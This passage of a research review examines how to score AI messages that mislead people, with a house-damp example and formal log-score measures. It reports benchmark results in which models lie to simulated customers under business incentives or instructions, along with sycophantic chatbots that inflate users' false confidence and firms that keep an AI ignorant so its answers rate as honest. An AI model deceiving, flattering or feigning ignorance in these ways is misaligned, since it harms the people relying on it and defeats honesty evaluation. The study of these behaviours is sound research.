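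Before the conversation, with no customer present and no business pressure, the same model reads the policy and the record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. Only cases in which the customer is entitled and the model has said so are scored. The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three conditions. In the "emergent" condition, it has a private business reason to avoid paying but no instruction to lie. In the "instructed" condition, it is told to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. In the honest control, it has no conflicting incentive. A judge model, GPT-5.1, then looks for false claims and must quote the agent's exact words to support each finding.

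The table gives the share of scored conversations that contained a lie, averaged over three levels of initial customer trust.

| Model | Incentive only (%) | Told to lie (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 95.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 44.3 | 96.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.1 | 93.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 38.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 37.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36.2 | 90.6 |
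| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.4 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.0 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.0 | 91.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 23.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.5 | 87.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.6 | 83.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 1.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The knowledge check makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for these false denials. But it covers only the entitlement, so an invented fee or deadline might still be an error. The check also removes every case in which the model was wrong. The three targets are the same in the remaining cases, so the results can't help us choose between them.

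### Comparing statements with separate beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, keeps the cases in which the model is wrong. It compares a model's statement under pressure, its answer when asked neutrally, and the truth. A statement that differs from the neutral answer is a lie, and a neutral answer that differs from the truth is an inaccuracy, so a model can be honest and wrong.

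The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request for a press statement. The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes/no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. They also avoid prompts that mention new evidence, since these might change what the model believes.

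Of the ten models whose lying rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Measuring against the truth ranked the same models differently from measuring against the sender's belief, which is strong evidence that the choice of benchmark matters in practice.

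Later results are more mixed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for writing software, found honesty scores of around 45 per cent for most of the models it compared, but 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public test on 12 models that handle images and text, and found high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It also cautions that MASK uses single questions and answers, very different from the longer social game in its own experiments.

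MASK and KnownLieBench both test what the model states. MASK excludes lies of omission by design, and KnownLieBench requires a false claim that the judge can quote, so the reply about the kitchen and bathrooms would pass both. KnownLieBench also records whether the simulated customer catches the lie. In 11 models that lied often, the detection rate without instructions to lie fell from about 72 per cent with a distrustful customer to 32 per cent with a trusting one, while the frequency of lying hardly changed. But the benchmark records detection only as yes or no and does not measure the customer's credence. Neither benchmark gives the model's credence, because an AI that is 60 per cent sure of damp could give the same neutral answer as one that is 99 per cent sure. Both offer ways to elicit the sender's belief, but an evaluator would still have to attach a number to it and measure the buyer's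 belief separately.

### When the answer depends on the question

An elicited belief may depend heavily on how the evaluator asks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) had models estimate the probabilities of different returns on a single asset the next day, and found that the coherence of their answers depended on the prompt and the method of asking. Adding information sometimes made the answers less coherent. *Position* (2026) proposes to audit honesty by testing whether a model's expressed confidence matches its internal probabilities when the prompt is reframed. But as *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out, the confidence a model states and the probabilities it gives to the next word are different measurements. Context can also change the belief itself, or lead a model to play a role, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025).

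Another problem with asking afterwards is that the question itself may prompt the answer. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open-weight models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run up to that point had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, because the question had prompted the choice. By the same reasoning, he argues that the simple follow-up question in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* shows what a model favours after that question, and may not show what it believed when it gave its earlier answer. The objection also weakens one of MASK's supporting checks, in which GPT-4o's later admissions of lying agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6 per cent of the time.

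Shkolnikov's own control shows, however, that later questions can recover a state that really existed. When the text had already fixed a secret choice, the models gave that choice a probability of about 99.9 per cent when questioned later. For the damp house, an evaluator could copy the conversation up to just before the reply and ask the model for its credence at that point.

Repeating the question also helps. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the model the evidence in a separate context that doesn't mention actions or payoffs, asks for a probability five times, and uses the average as the reference belief. Averaging works well with the KL measure. With the buyer's prior as the comparison point, the selective answer scores 0.405t − 0.134(1 − t), where t is the AI's credence. This is linear in t, so the score for the average credence equals the average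 of the scores.

The formula also shows how much an error in t changes the score. If the AI's five answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.75, the score would range from 0.109 to 0.271. The reply counts as misleading for any credence above 0.248, so moderate noise changes the size of the score but not whether the reply counts as misleading. Noise can change that classification when the receiver ends up near the sender's belief. For example, a message that moves a buyer from 0.55 to 0.65 scores +0.021 if the AI's credence is 0.55 and −0.021 if it is 0.65, but both scores are small.

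### Whether a model has one credence

Better questions would not help if a model had no single credence to find. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models have one. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. They then inferred one number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

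This worked well for highly capable models. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Allowing a second number did not detectably improve them. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the number inferred from many answers. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often needed a higher credence to act when the prompt presented the decision as a bet.

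In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a different test on medical diagnosis. They asked models for a probability and a decision in separate contexts, then checked whether the decision helped to predict the true diagnosis once the stated probability was known. It did, which means the models had information that their stated probabilities left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models. The test is useful here because an AI that misleads a buyer might also understate its credence to an evaluator. Its advice about surveys at different prices, given in conversations that don't mention the evaluation, could expose the difference.

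These results cover only questions with two possible answers, in settings where the models had little reason to hide what they thought. Still, they are good evidence that capable models act on something close to a credence. That credence belongs more to a particular conversation than to the model as a whole. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the line of reasoning they followed. The relevant belief is therefore the one held by the copy that answered the buyer.

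If the answers remain inconsistent, an evaluator can report the range of scores or follow MASK and record no belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" when researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true. If the sender's belief is the benchmark, misleading would also be undefined in that case.

### Rewards for not finding out

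The most serious objection remains even if evaluators can read the AI's credence perfectly. The firm that trains its AI never to look at repair histories leaves it with a credence in damp of 0.10. If this AI gives the selective answer, with the same effect on the buyer, the score is −0.080, which counts the reply as helpful. The buyer is no better informed than before, but the AI's ignorance has changed the answer's rating from misleading to helpful. Evans and colleagues concluded from cases like this that enforcing honesty alone would probably be insufficient.

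A model can also reason its way to a convenient view while composing an answer. *Trilemma* (2026) gives agents tasks in which honesty conflicts with keeping information confidential. In one example, the agent first acknowledges in the reasoning that calling a colleague strong for a task would contradict her own assessment, but then concludes that "it's not a lie". An evaluator can address this by using the agent's credence from before it started considering what to say, but this doesn't correct for ignorance built in during training.

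*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) replies that the problem comes from defining honesty too simply. On its stricter definition, a negligent falsehood is dishonest because it gives the listener reason to distrust the speaker. This may well be a better definition, but it requires more than agreement with the speaker's belief, so it doesn't help a score that uses only the sender's credence.

Responsibility could instead pass to the developer. Starace and colleagues argue that wilful ignorance is not a problem for algorithms, because developers decide what their systems operate on and are responsible for that choice. In the damp house example, the firm would then count as the sender, and its own credence, informed by the repair histories, would be the benchmark. This works if somebody at the firm has looked at the histories, but if everyone avoided looking, the firm's credence is no better than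 the AI's.

An evaluator could also score a second proposition, that the AI has checked the repair history. Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure that it hasn't checked, and its confident reply raises the buyer's credence that it has from 0.50 to 0.80. Measured against the AI's own belief, the reply misled the buyer on this point by 0.902. This second score detects an AI that hides its ignorance, but the score for damp is still −0.080. The reply counts as misleading about the house itself only if the target includes what the AI would have believed if it had looked.

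## What the evidence supports as the benchmark

The firm that kept its AI from seeing repair histories gave the AI a convenient belief, but it did not change what the histories contained. An evaluator can therefore measure how far the buyer's belief ended up from the full-information posterior, the belief that the available evidence supports, regardless of what the AI believed.

For a yes/no question, Bayes' rule gives the target t from the prior π and the evidence E:

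t/(1 − t) = π/(1 − π) × P(E if damp)/P(E if dry)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the house has damp than if it doesn't. Suppose half the houses of this age in the town have damp, so the prior is 0.50 and the odds are 1. The buyer has uploaded photographs of stains that are twice as likely in a damp house as in a dry one. The AI also learned in training that the house next door has damp, which is twice as likely if this house has it too. If the two are otherwise independent, the odds become 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, a credence of 0.80. The AI gave this evidence too little weight, so its credence was only 0.60.

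The buyer's divergence from 0.80 is 0.534 at the prior, 0.832 after the selective answer and 0.193 after the candid answer. The selective answer therefore raised the divergence by 0.298 from the prior and left it 0.639 higher than a candid answer would have.

### Bad luck and bad reasoning

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe two honest football referees who both get a call wrong. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, but this time they wrongly report that an onside player is offside. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks someone has bribed them, so when they report that a player is onside, he rules the player offside. Nobody in the first referee's position could have done better, whereas the second had all the information he needed to make the right call.

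To score the two calls, suppose a spectator starts with a credence of 0.50 in offside and then adopts the referee's, which is 0.99 for the first referee and, say, 0.90 for the second. The table uses the spectator's prior as the comparison point.

| Target | Unlucky referee | Suspicious referee |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3.912 | 1.609 |
| The referee's own belief | −0.637 | −0.368 |
| What the evidence supports | −0.637 | 1.609 |

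The unlucky referee misled the spectator more than the suspicious one did if we measure from the truth, and neither misled anyone if we measure from their own beliefs. Most people would want to say that the suspicious referee misled the spectator more. Only the evidence gives that result when used as the benchmark, which is the main argument for using it.

Evans and colleagues draw a similar line for negligent falsehoods. They would judge negligence by the information the AI had access to, how well AI systems of the time can understand the topic, and the field's standards of evidence. They would not penalize an AI for trusting an outside source it had good reason to believe, but they would hold the developer responsible for misleading information that the developer itself supplied. By the same reasoning, a firm that gives its AI a doctored survey should not benefit from the lower credence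 the survey supports, so the evaluator should use the firm's evidence instead.

The gap between what an AI believes and what its evidence supports may shrink as AI systems improve. Friedl and colleagues draw on a theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent able to act optimally however its environment shifts must have learned a nearly accurate model of that environment. Such an agent would make few of the suspicious referee's mistakes, but it could still make mistakes like the first referee's, because an agent with a good model can still lack evidence.

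In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects to definitions of deception that look only at the effect on the listener, because they treat simple failures and strategic deception alike. His definition requires the system to represent the claim as false and to want the listener to believe it, so the suspicious referee would not count as a deceiver. This objection is a good reason not to use the score as a test for scheming. It is a weaker reason to reject the score as a measure of how far a message misled, since an incompetent adviser can also leave people with worse beliefs than the evidence warranted.

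### Choosing the prior, the evidence and the reasoning

To calculate the target, an evaluator must choose a prior, a body of evidence and an amount of reasoning. The table shows how far the selective answer's score moves when only one of these choices changes.

| Choice | Target | Score against the buyer's prior | Score against the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.80 | 0.298 | 0.639 |
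| Start from the buyer's prior of 0.30 | 0.632 | 0.207 | 0.406 |
| Count only the conversation | 0.667 | 0.226 | 0.454 |
| Add a repair record showing past damp treatment | 0.96 | 0.384 | 0.861 |
| Add a repair record showing new damp-proofing | 0.20 | −0.026 | −0.193 |
| Allow only the reasoning the AI did | 0.60 | 0.190 | 0.362 |
| Allow a much closer study of the photographs | 0.95 | 0.379 | 0.847 |

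Starting from the buyer's prior has some appeal because the target is then what this buyer should have concluded from the AI's evidence. It also accounts for anything the buyer already knew, such as a musty smell at the viewing. But the buyer's prior may be the result of an earlier misleading message. If a previous conversation had pushed the buyer down to 0.05, the same evidence would support a belief of only 0.174, and the first deception would make the second look milder. The AI's prior has a similar weakness, since a developer could train the AI to start from 0.05. A prior that neither party controls is safer, such as the frequency of damp in similar houses, if somebody has recorded it. In this example, the choice of prior affects the size of the score more than its sign. Compared with the buyer's earlier belief, the selective answer counts as misleading for any starting prior above about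 0.08.

The choice of evidence matters more. Counting only the conversation would excuse an AI that ignored common knowledge. It would be easier to apply, though, because an evaluator can read the whole conversation but can't easily establish what a model retained from its training.

Counting evidence that the AI could have looked up raises a different problem, because it brings back the luck that this benchmark was meant to remove. Suppose the AI could have opened the repair record in a few seconds but didn't. If the record shows new damp-proofing, the correct credence is 0.20. The selective answer left the buyer with that same credence, so it counts as helpful even though the AI hadn't read the record. The luck does average out, since with these figures the record would show past treatment in 79 per cent of such cases and new damp-proofing in the other 21 per cent. The average target is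 then 0.80 and the average score is 0.298, the same as without the record.

The evidence benchmark detects wilful ignorance only if "available" evidence includes sources that the firm chose not to open. The AI that the firm kept away from repair histories might have reasoned perfectly from the evidence it had and reached a credence of 0.10. If only that evidence counts, the target is 0.10 and the score is −0.080, the same as when the AI's own belief was the benchmark.

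Depending on how much reasoning the evaluator allows, this benchmark can become either of the other two targets. If the evaluator allows only the reasoning that the AI actually did, the target is the AI's own belief. With unlimited reasoning, the target is the truth on any question that the evidence settles. In pure mathematics, this would mean blaming an AI for every theorem it had failed to prove. Friedl and colleagues set the issue aside by assuming that every agent makes the best use of its model of the world. Evans and colleagues refer to what AI systems of the time can understand, which suggests a workable middle position. The benchmark could be the credence that a good current system would reach in the time it had to reply. That standard would rise as systems improve.

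### A target the receiver would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) instead calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think. He suggests using KL divergence to measure the distance from those beliefs. He counts far more evidence than the AI may have had, but he doesn't assume that the person reasons well.

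Tarsney deliberately avoids the question of what people ought to believe. An AI designed to align beliefs with the evidence might conceal a vaccine's side effects from someone who would overreact to them. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.99 that the vaccine is safe, and a listener at 0.95 would drop to 0.80 after hearing about a rare side effect. With the evidence as the benchmark, telling the listener about the side effect misleads them by 0.156, so an AI trained to minimize this score would not mention it.

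This is a strong argument against training an AI on the score alone, whether the benchmark is the evidence or the truth, but it is less persuasive against using the evidence to assess what a message did. Tarsney's alternative also has a drawback. If the buyer would still dismiss the damp after looking through every survey and photograph, that dismissal would be the benchmark. He prefers this to letting developers or regulators decide which beliefs are rational.

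### The rational agent benchmark

Researchers who study how people read charts and forecasts already use an ideal reasoner as a standard. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares people who make decisions from a display with an imaginary rational agent facing the same task. The agent knows how often each display occurs with each state of the world. Without the display, it acts on its prior, and its average payoff is the "rational baseline". With the display, it updates by Bayes' rule and picks the best action, and its average payoff is the "rational benchmark". The difference between the two payoffs is the value of the information. It limits how much the display can help, because nobody using the same display can be expected to beat the benchmark.

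In one worked example, an agent must decide whether to salt a car park overnight. The agent loses 100 points if it doesn't salt and the car park freezes, and 10 if it salts and the car park doesn't freeze. The chance of freezing is equally likely to be 0.62, 4.78, 10.56 or 15.87 per cent, and a display shows which. Without the display, the agent knows only the average chance, 7.96 per cent, so it never salts and loses 7.96 points a night on average. With the display, it salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses an average of 5.69. The display can therefore save at most 2.27 points a night. A display that showed only the expected temperature would save nothing, because that temperature is the same every night.

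The method also works with the log score if the agent's task is to report a credence. In this example, the display improves the agent's average score from 0.278 to 0.251. The gain of 0.027 is the mutual information between the display and the weather, a quantity that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also uses to value advice from an AI. To apply the method to a misleading message, an evaluator would give the agent the sender's evidence instead of a display. The agent's credence would then be the full-information posterior.

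Wu and colleagues used the method to reanalyse a 2018 experiment on bus travel. In each of 40 trials, participants saw a display predicting when a bus would arrive and chose when to go to the stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute they spent on another activity before leaving, lost 14 for each minute of waiting and earned 14 for each minute at their destination. An agent that ignored the display and always left at the best fixed time would average 1,078.7 coins, compared with 1,171.8 for one that used the display perfectly.

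In the original study, half of all decisions made with the best display earned more than 95 per cent of the optimum. Ignoring the display in this scenario would have earned 92.1 per cent, so a person who earned exactly 95 per cent would have gained only 37 per cent of what the display could offer. In the reanalysis, participants' choices in this scenario reflected over 80 per cent of the available information. They had mostly understood the displays, and lost more by choosing badly than by misreading them.

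However, the ideal agent can be an unrealistic standard. One display in the experiment gave only the average arrival time, with no information about uncertainty. Wu and colleagues still count it as fully informative, because each set of arrival times had a different average and the agent could recognize the whole set from that one number, which no ordinary passenger could do. The benchmark is an upper limit, so falling short of it doesn't show that the display was at fault.

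*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later used the method to reanalyse an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but remained well short of the benchmark. They followed the AI too often, but following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more.

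*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this benchmark to spotting deepfake videos, using judgments from 5,524 people. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the total information value, and people's unaided judgments about 15 per cent. When people saw the predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30 per cent. Receivers can therefore end up far from what the evidence supports even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

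The value of information also helps decide which unread sources should count as available. Suppose a repair record would raise the commission-earning firm's AI's estimate of the chance of a £2,000 loss from 0.10 to 0.80 in one case in ten, and lower it to 0.022 in the rest. Without the record, the buyer skips the £500 survey and expects to lose £200. With it, they order the survey only when the record is bad, and expect to lose £90. The record is worth £110 to the buyer and takes seconds to read, so the firm has little excuse for leaving it unread.

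### Can anyone calculate it?

One objection is that nobody can work out the correct credence for most of what people ask an AI. The rational agent needs to know how often each piece of evidence occurs with each answer, but a real conversation about a particular house happens only once. Wu and colleagues themselves exclude questions that have no correct answer to score against.

In their study of reliance, Guo and colleagues had this problem with written evidence. No two documents were the same, so they could only put limits on the benchmark. For the upper limit, they treated each document as if it revealed its own outcome. This makes the evidence benchmark the same as the truth benchmark, because an agent that has seen every outcome is never uncertain. For the lower limit, they grouped similar documents and calculated the best response to each group, which throws away some of the evidence.

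In a later paper, Guo and colleagues instead train a statistical model to predict the outcome from the evidence and use its predictions as the correct credences. They trained image models on 12,228 chest X-rays, with blood tests as the outcome. This method could work for damp if somebody had thousands of surveyed houses, but it would not work for the effect of minimum wages on employment.

Tarsney's standard is no easier to apply. He estimates that testing a single model by giving people the relevant information and time to think would take thousands of hours of human work. He suggests doing this once for each generation of AI and training another system to predict the results.

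The objection has much less force when the evaluator creates the evidence. An experimenter could invent houses, give each a 50 per cent chance of damp, and show the AI a reading from a meter that reads "wet" in 80 per cent of damp houses and 20 per cent of dry ones. The correct credence that a house is damp is 0.80 after one wet reading and 0.94 after two independent ones. It is easy to calculate because the experimenter has fixed the prior and the evidence. Some houses with wet readings will still be dry, so the evidence will sometimes support a high credence in something false.

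Such a test has to use invented facts that the AI has no reason to doubt. Otherwise the AI's training may conflict with the experimenter's figures, as may have happened with the nutritionist who warned about giving up carbohydrates. The test also shows only how the AI behaves when the evidence comes with known probabilities, and the AI may behave differently when it talks about a real house.

For real questions, a range of benchmark beliefs is often enough. If surveyors who examined the AI's evidence put the chance of damp anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, the selective answer scores between 0.136 and 0.379 against the buyer's earlier belief. The surveyors disagree about the number, but all of them would call the answer misleading. A range is less useful when it includes both the reader's earlier belief and the belief the message moved them to. If economists put the chance that a minimum wage rise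 will cost jobs anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, and an AI moves a reader from 0.40 to 0.60, the score runs from +0.162 to −0.162, and the evaluator can't tell whether the message misled the reader.

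## The receiver's earlier belief as the benchmark

The buyer of a damp house has a log score of 1.204 before asking and 1.609 after hearing the selective answer. If the earlier belief is the benchmark, a message misleads when it leaves the receiver worse off than before, so only the increase of 0.405 counts against the answer. This fits the ordinary meaning of "mislead", since leading someone in the wrong direction implies a starting point.

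The receiver's earlier belief is usually the easiest benchmark to measure. An evaluator asks for the receiver's credence before and after the message, and doesn't have to guess what the receiver would have thought in a different conversation.

### Skyrms's test and the shell game

Skyrms proposed an influential test of this kind in his 2010 book *Signals*. On his test, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. With only two states, these conditions are equivalent because the two probabilities sum to one. With three or more states they can differ, and Fallis and Lewis argue that the condition about false states counts some signals as misleading when they mislead nobody.

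Their counterexample to Skyrms's test is a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under the first of three cups, and a player turns over the third. The player's credences start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and move to (1/2, 1/2, 0) on seeing that the third cup is empty. Skyrms's test counts this evidence as misleading because it raises the player's credence that the ball is under the second cup, which is false. But the player has only ruled out a place where the ball isn't. The credence in the right cup rose in the same proportion, and the player's log score improved from 1.099 to 0.693 (lower is better).

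A change of belief and its reversal can also both fail the test. Suppose the first of three states is true and a receiver starts with equal credences in all of them. A signal that shifts the credences to 40, 40 and 20 per cent fails because the second state gained, and a second signal that undoes the shift fails because the third state gained. If the second signal instead shifts the credences to 50, 25 and 25 per cent, it fails for the same reason. Yet this shift and the first one together raise the credence in the true state and lower it in both false ones, so the combined change passes.

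Fallis and Lewis conclude that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, but they don't commit to one measure of accuracy. With the log score, a signal misleads if and only if it lowers the receiver's credence in the true state. Other measures sometimes give a different result. Suppose the first state is true and a signal moves the receiver's credences from (0.31, 0.68, 0.01) to (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). The log score gets slightly worse, but the Brier score improves because the credence in false states is no longer concentrated on one of them.

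The correction removes Skyrms's counterexample to Kant's view that universal deception is impossible. The counterexample was a game in which every signal deceives by Skyrms's test. Fallis and Lewis find no deception in it, because each signal merely rules out a false state, as the empty cup does. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, had objected to calling a similar example deceptive, because the sender says something true but weaker than it could have said.

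### Three differences from the prior

Skyrms's senders observe the state of the world, so he had no reason to consider any target but the truth. The same subtraction works with the other two targets. For a house that has damp, the table shows the buyer's divergence from each target before and after the selective answer. It also shows how much a candid answer would have changed that divergence.

| Target | Before | After the selective answer | Change | Change from a candid answer |
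|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.204 | 1.609 | +0.405 | −0.511 |
| The AI's own belief | 0.192 | 0.382 | +0.190 | −0.172 |
| What the evidence supports | 0.534 | 0.832 | +0.298 | −0.341 |

Under all three targets, the selective answer misled the buyer and a candid one would have helped. If the house is dry, both changes in the top row reverse, and the other two rows stay the same. So even with the prior as the benchmark, we still have to choose a target.

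Godfrey-Smith asks what use it is to a receiver to learn how the probabilities have changed, once the receiver knows what they now are. This suggests a limit to what the prior can contribute. A buyer with a credence of 0.20 that there is damp will skip the £500 survey whether that credence fell from 0.30 or rose from 0.10. The prior doesn't help to predict what the buyer will do or what it will cost them, but it does separate the AI's contribution from the buyer's earlier mistakes.

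### Why a well-informed receiver gains on average

A receiver who knows the sender's strategy and updates correctly can't be misled on average by this standard, however hostile the sender is. Write P(s) for the receiver's prior credence in state s, and σ(m | s) for the probability that the sender gives message m in that state. The receiver then expects message m with an overall probability of:

P(m) = Σ P(s) σ(m | s), summed over the states

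By Bayes' rule, the posterior is P(s | m) = P(s) σ(m | s)/P(m). If s is the true state, the message improves the receiver's log score by:

ln P(s | m) − ln P(s) = ln [σ(m | s)/P(m)]

Averaging over the messages that the sender might give in state s, the gain is:

G(s) = Σ σ(m | s) ln [σ(m | s)/P(m)]

This is the KL divergence between the messages that the sender gives in state s and the messages that the receiver expected, and a KL divergence is never negative. To see why, use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1:

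−G(s) = Σ σ(m | s) ln [P(m)/σ(m | s)] ≤ Σ [P(m) − σ(m | s)] ≤ 0

The sums run over the messages the sender uses in state s, so the σ terms add up to 1 and the P(m) terms add up to at most 1.

If the prior is also correct, the average of G(s) over the states, Σ P(s) G(s), is the mutual information between the state and the message. It is zero only if the sender sends each message with the same probability in every state, so that the messages carry no information about the state.

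Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that the gain can't be negative in any single state, a result they trace through the statistician I. J. Good to Alan Turing. The prior doesn't have to be correct, as long as it gives the true state some credence. In their example, a player has a credence of 0.10 that a die is loaded, which would make it show a five one time in five instead of one time in six. If the die is loaded, four throws out of five will show another number and lower her credence to 0.096, while a five will raise it to 0.118. Any one throw will probably make her belief less accurate, but her log score improves by 0.003 on average.

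A single message from a sender can mislead a receiver more than a die can. This reference opened with a signal that lowered a receiver's credence in the true state from 1/2 to 1/3. That signal belongs to a strategy that Fallis and Lewis call Signaling System 2.1, in which the sender has three messages and the states are equally likely.

| State | Message | How often this occurs | Credence in the true state afterwards | Gain in log score |
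|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | M1 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 0.288 |
| S1 | M3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| S2 | M1 | 3/16 | 1/3 | −0.405 |
| S2 | M2 | 3/16 | 1 | 0.693 |
| S2 | M3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |

A receiver who hears M1 in state S2 loses 0.405, the same amount that the buyer of a damp house loses from the selective answer. But the receiver gains 0.162 on average across the table, and 0.108 on average even in S2 alone, because M2 fully reveals the state.

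The guarantee covers the receiver's accuracy but not their payoff. In Fallis and Lewis's game, a receiver who hears nothing chooses a safe act worth 6 points in either state. In S2, M1 leads the receiver to an act worth nothing, M2 to one worth 10, and M3 to the safe act, for an average of 5.25. So in that state the messages make the receiver more accurate on average but lower their average payoff. Over both states together, the average payoff rises from 6 to 7.125.

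In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that we should judge averages like these. He sees sender and receiver as jointly running a channel from states to acts, with individual signals only a means to that end. For one of Skyrms's games, he works out a channel midway along the range of best compromises between the two parties' interests. One of its messages lowers the receiver's credence in the true state from 0.33 to 0.30 and causes a loss of 0.105, but the average gain is 0.511. Calling the sender manipulative seems wrong if the two parties might have agreed to this arrangement in advance. The argument works well for parties who deal with each other repeatedly and understand the terms. But a house buyer who asks an AI one question hasn't agreed to any such arrangement, and may never receive the gains that were supposed to offset the loss.

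### Receivers who misjudge the sender

The proof assumes that the receiver knows σ, in which case even heavy bias can be harmless. In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), a bias that the receiver can predict doesn't distort their belief, because they allow for it.

Suppose instead that the receiver has the right prior but the wrong idea of the strategy, and so ends with credences q(s | m) where the correct ones are P(s | m). The average gain becomes:

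average gain = mutual information − average of D(P(· | m), q(· | m))

The last term is the receiver's loss from misreading the sender. If this loss exceeds the information in the messages, the sender misleads the receiver on average.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the houses such buyers ask about have damp. The buyer's drop from 0.30 to 0.20 makes sense if the reply about the kitchen and bathrooms is only 7/12 as likely for a damp house as for a dry one. If the AI instead mentions clean rooms whenever it can, and gives this reply equally often for both, the reply carries no information and buyers who hear it lose 0.028 on average. If the AI changes the subject when it suspects damp, and so gives the reply 1.5 times as often for damp houses as for dry ones, they lose 0.077 on average.

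Sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with the user, are a better-studied case. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who states a hypothesis and receives examples the AI chose to fit it. The user treats these examples as a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. Across many users, the average credence in each hypothesis stays the same, but each user becomes more confident in their own. The log score penalizes this heavily. If everyone starts with a credence of 0.50 in the truth, and half end at 0.90 and half at 0.10, the average credence hasn't changed, but the average log score has worsened from 0.693 to 1.204.

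They tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another sequence from a version of GPT-5.1.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random among even numbers | 29.5 | −56.8 |
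| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9 | +5.4 |

The AI was instructed to confirm people's guesses using only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so its examples could mislead without being false. Among people who used this AI and never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points. If someone's confidence in a wrong rule rises from 60 to 70 per cent, and the right rule keeps the same share of the remaining probability, their log score worsens by 0.288.

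But the experiment doesn't measure that directly. Participants rated their confidence in their current guess, which could change between rounds, and weren't asked for their credence in the true rule. The group with random sequences was also missing 16.1 per cent of its final ratings, compared with 1.8 per cent in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed. The difference in confidence between these groups is so large that the missing ratings probably don't explain it.

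*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who reason perfectly about a yes/no question, starting from a belief of 0.50. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion and the bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial bot picks a true piece at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever claim best supports the user's opinion, true or not. When users believed that an always-sycophantic bot was impartial, half of them reached 99 per cent confidence in the false answer. If the other half became equally sure of the true answer, the average log score rose from 0.693 to 2.308.

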